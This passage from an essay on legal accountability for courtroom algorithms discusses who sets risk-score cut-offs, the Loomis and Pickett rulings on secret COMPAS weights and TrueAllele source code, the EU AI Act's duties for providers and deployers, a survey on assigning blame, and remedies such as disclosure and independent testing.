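| What to predict | A bail tool predicts new arrests instead of missed hearings | The legislature or the courts, because bail law determines which risks count | Only if the score sheet or manual names the outcome |
| Which exceptions to encode | A lease program has no exception for a tenant who kept the landlord's trust | The legislature and the courts | The user can read the exceptions in the code, but not the missing ones |
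| What to conclude when proof is missing | A tenant loses because he can't prove a phone call | The legislature and the courts, through the rules on who must prove what | Rarely, because it matters only when evidence runs out |
| Where to set a cut-off | "Medium risk" starts at 3 points | The legislature or the court using the tool | Only if the sheet shows the points and the cut-offs |
| What to rank first | A search program puts an alibi message in 9,000th place | Each side, for its own search | The user sees the order but usually not the reason for it |
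| When to update | A tool compares defendants with people released ten years ago | The court using the tool, on a schedule set in advance | Only if the sheet gives the version and the age of the data |

Developers don't necessarily want this power. A program can't print "medium risk" without a cut-off, so if the court doesn't supply one, the developer has to. A developer can reasonably propose any of these choices, as long as someone with the authority to make it has understood and accepted it.

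A bad choice can also go unnoticed for a long time. The Italian program's requirement for two pieces of evidence, for example, made no difference in any of its four demonstration cases. Updating a tool changes the group it compares a defendant with, even though it looks like routine maintenance. Old data can make the scores wrong, but frequent updates can give two people with the same record different scores a month apart.

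### Can a judge answer for something she can't check?

The argument for changing this arrangement has three premises:

1. The person who signs a decision is responsible for it.
2. A person can be responsible for something only if she is able to check it.
3. Judges and lawyers often can't check the assumptions in their software.

Together, these claims imply that judges are responsible for things they can't be responsible for. To avoid this contradiction, either developers must make the tools checkable, other people must share the responsibility, or the court must stop using the tool for that decision.

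English judges accept the first premise, since their own rules make them fully accountable for any AI output they use. But signing a judgment doesn't settle who is to blame for an error in it. If a judge relies on a skilful forgery, she has to correct the judgment, but the forger is at fault. A developer who hides a known error is in a similar position to the forger. Putting too much blame on developers is also risky, because a judge who can blame the software may take less care.

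A more serious objection to the second premise is that judges already rely on experts they can't fully check. A judge can't repeat a pathologist's examination, and few judges could follow every step of a DNA analysis, but accepting such evidence isn't generally considered irresponsible.

Courts have ways to make up for what a judge doesn't know. An expert has to show relevant qualifications and answer questions, and the other side can call its own expert. The judge can therefore rely on evidence without understanding every step, as long as she has good reason to think that somebody independent could have found a serious mistake. This requirement is easier to defend than one of full understanding, but some software still fails to meet it.

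A good track record can also justify trust. People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, and a court could rely on a well-tested DNA program in the same way. But a good record can't justify the choice of cut-off, so somebody has to defend that separately.

The third premise is true of only some assumptions. A lawyer can open the cases that a research tool cites, and anyone with the formula can recalculate a bail score, but nobody can do that when the formula is secret. The Los Angeles court staff who spend four minutes on each file could in theory check everything in it, but they don't have time.

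### Wisconsin allows a secret score

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016, shows how hard it can be to challenge a formula that nobody in the courtroom has seen. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to the less serious charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent.

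Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high on all three kinds of risk COMPAS measured. The report warned that such scores weren't meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge still mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The two sentences added up to 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

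Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking the scores' accuracy. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it said that the report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's past, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. Checking the answers would let a defendant catch a typing error. But if COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, correct answers would still produce a misleading score, and Loomis could not have discovered this from the report.

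The argument about gender shows the problem even more clearly, because the two sides disagreed about what the software did. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought it scored men and women in the same way, then compared each person with others of the same gender. The first method would raise his score, while the second could lower it, because men reoffend more on average. The court held that using gender made the tool more accurate, but it did not establish which method the tool used.

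The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with COMPAS scores must warn them that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret;
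- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on people in Wisconsin;
- the developer designed it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

The warnings are useful, but they don't show the judge whether a particular score is too high or too low. The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to enforce. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may be true, but the bail judges who followed prosecutors' recommendations also believed they had ignored them. If the other reasons are sufficient, it is unclear what the score adds.

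Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused to let its developer, Northpointe, file a brief. Abrahamson considered this a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get". Northpointe had an obvious interest in defending its product, but the judges could have allowed for that.

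### New Jersey opens the code

Five years later, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), gave a defendant access to secret software. Police in Jersey City had seen two men fire into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his path. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the DNA from the revolver was unsuitable for that method. TrueAllele, one of the two programs that had given conflicting results for the plastic bag, identified him as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

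No New Jersey court had yet ruled on whether TrueAllele was reliable, so the trial judge held a hearing to decide whether experts generally accepted it. The developer's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers had written.

The developer offered an inspection in which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes, would be under video surveillance, and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for breaking the agreement. The expert also objected that he couldn't run the code. Perlin said that the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading them all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Reviewers could concentrate on the most important parts, but his estimate shows why a defence lawyer who is given the code also needs an expert with time and the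 means to run tests.

The trial judge refused the defence's request, and the appeal court reversed that decision. Under its ruling, defendants can see the code of such new DNA software, along with records of testing, faults and changes, if they show a specific need for it. The judge has to consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
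- how to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- any other relevant facts of the case.

A protective order, which forbids the defence from sharing the material, would deal with the risk from competitors.

The prosecution reasonably replied by pointing to testing. The developer cited more than 30 validation studies and publications, and testing a program on DNA from known people shows directly how often it is wrong, while reading the code may reveal only harmless faults. But tests cover only the samples tried. Two computer scientists who supported the defence also told the court that 35 of the 36 studies involved the developer's current or former staff or law enforcement agencies. According to Upturn, a group that supported the defence, the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited.

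The history of a DNA program called FST also influenced the court. New York City's medical examiner had developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered access to its code, reviewers found that the program didn't follow the method in its published studies. The two computer scientists said that it contained a hidden function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city announced that it would phase the program out.

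Some of the other examples are disputed. The two scientists described at least 13 coding faults in STRmix, one of which led to new likelihood ratios in 24 criminal cases. STRmix (2021) replied that the briefs contained incorrect information. In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors accused one of the scientists of misrepresenting the evidence. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutor in Pickett's case also asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. The argument for access doesn't depend on who is right about STRmix, because a defendant can't find out whether a program's faults are harmless if only the developer can examine it.

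Access to the code also has limits. It wouldn't have settled which result from the plastic bag to believe, because both developers already knew that the threshold explained most of the difference.

The two rulings are legally compatible. Loomis challenged a sentence, and the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. Pickett challenged new scientific evidence before a jury could hear it. But a prison sentence matters to a defendant at least as much as one piece of evidence, so it is hard to justify giving him less chance to examine the software used in sentencing him.

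### The EU divides the duties in advance

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anyone brings a case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates the act's "providers" with developers and its "deployers" with users. Broadly, the provider of a high-risk system must test it, document it and explain how to use it. The deployer must follow those instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and watch for problems. If a court buys a program that helps judges apply the law, the vendor is the provider and the court is the deployer, so both have duties, as does the judge who signs the decision.

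Deployers take on a provider's duties if they put their own name on a system, substantially modify it or start using it for a high-risk purpose, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A court whose technical staff set up an ordinary chatbot to apply the law to cases could therefore have to test it as a vendor would. This seems fair, because the court would have made the choice that created the risk.

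In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, involving a human doesn't change a system's classification. This matters for courts because almost every vendor can say that a judge makes the final decision.

The draft treats lawyers' own tools differently. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, they fall outside the category for the administration of justice because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same research program could then be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a defence lawyer does. This distinction makes some sense because the other side can answer a lawyer's mistakes. But if a defence lawyer's tool misses the best argument for her client, the prosecutor may have no reason to mention it.

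The duties for judicial systems won't apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

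Some courts may have even longer. A privacy think tank's timeline lists August 2030 as the date for a separate rule on high-risk systems intended for public authorities (FPF, 2026).

The law presumes that providers who follow a published standard meet the matching requirements. The people who write the standards will therefore strongly influence how much testing is enough. A standard could require a vendor to report how often a bail tool is wrong, but a court or legislature would still have to choose the cut-off.

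### Whom people with legal training blame

People with legal training don't all blame the person who makes the decision. In *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025), 150 law students and young legal professionals considered a program that ranks job applicants using information including their gender, age and ethnic background. They chose who would be held accountable if the program was unfair, and could choose more than one answer.

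| Who would be held accountable | Share who chose this |
|---|---:|
| The company using the system | 76% |
| The company that owns it | 67.3% |
| The team that developed it | 56.7% |
| The hiring manager who uses it | 52.7% |
| None of them | 2% |

Most participants named an organisation, while only about half named the individual user. If the answers carried over to courts, they would support holding the court and the vendor responsible along with the judge. But a hiring manager may have to use whatever the company buys, while a judge is usually freer to ignore a score. Most participants were also students, and more than four in five had no training in AI. Because the question was who "would" be held accountable, some may have predicted what would happen instead of saying what was right.

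In an earlier study by the same researchers and two colleagues, most computer science students and graduates held the development team accountable. This could mean that developers accept more responsibility than lawyers assign to them. But the participants were asked about a system they had built themselves, which may have made them more likely to name their own team.

In the newer study, 42 people thought everyone involved should be accountable. That is a reasonable way to assign blame but a poor way to organise checking, because each person may assume somebody else has done the checking.

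### What each remedy would have caught

Reformers have proposed several ways to make developers' choices easier to check. Past failures give some idea of how much each would help, although nobody can be sure what would have happened if it had been in place.

| Remedy | What it could have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing interpretive choices | Robodebt's averaging rule, or how COMPAS used gender | FST's departure from its published method |
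| Practitioners in the design team | The bankruptcy tools that took "undue hardship" from disability law | Errors in turning a lawyer's outline into code |
| Court-owned tools | The secrecy of COMPAS's weights | FST's faults, even though a public body owned it |
| Independent testing | A tool that predicts badly for local defendants | A cut-off that leads to too many needless detentions |
| Disclosure to the parties | Horizon's false shortfalls | Faults in cases where nobody can afford an expert |

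Publishing the choices takes little effort and helps people who will never go to court. It works best when the choice itself is wrong, as with robodebt. A lawyer can object to a choice that is described accurately, but she can't tell from the description whether the program follows it, and FST's published studies would have misled her about that.

Practitioners can help before anyone writes the code. In the bankruptcy experiment, the law students noticed the vague phrase, but most of their teams still got the clear part of the law wrong. A practitioner who only explains the statute at the start won't catch such errors, so she should also test the finished program. Even then, the client can ignore her advice, as the government may have done with robodebt.

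Court ownership would remove the commercial reason for secrecy and let a court choose its own cut-offs. It could also make local data easier to use, as in the mid-Atlantic city whose algorithm did better than most of its judges. But public bodies can be secretive too, as when New York's medical examiner tried to block the order to hand over FST's code. A court that built its own tool might also find it awkward to rule that the tool was unreliable.

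Independent testing spreads the cost of checking a program, since one good study can help every defendant whose case involves it. Such testing could have shown whether COMPAS worked in Wisconsin before any judge there used it at sentencing. But testing can't determine where to set the cut-off for risk scores, and a test that measures reoffending by counting arrests won't reveal the effects of uneven policing.

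Disclosure lets the person with the most to lose look for errors in the system. Access to Horizon's records might have helped sub-postmasters show that the shortfalls weren't real. But the usefulness of disclosure depends heavily on having help. Pickett had a public defender, a software expert and six supporting briefs from outside groups and experts. A defendant who pleads guilty early may never ask for the code.

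Disclosure can also be wasteful. The protective order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have limited use of the material to his own defence, so the next defendant might have had to pay for the same review. A judge could reduce this waste by letting experts report serious faults to other courts without publishing the code.

The best protection would probably combine these remedies, with a named person or body responsible for each check. The developer should answer for whether the tool works as described. The court that adopts it, or the legislature, should answer for the choice of cut-off and of what the tool predicts. The judge should answer for how she uses the result in the case before her.

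The checks also have to continue after the court starts using the tool, because a new version can contain new mistakes. A court could require the vendor to list every change and have an independent tester repeat the original tests before any judge sees a score from the new version.
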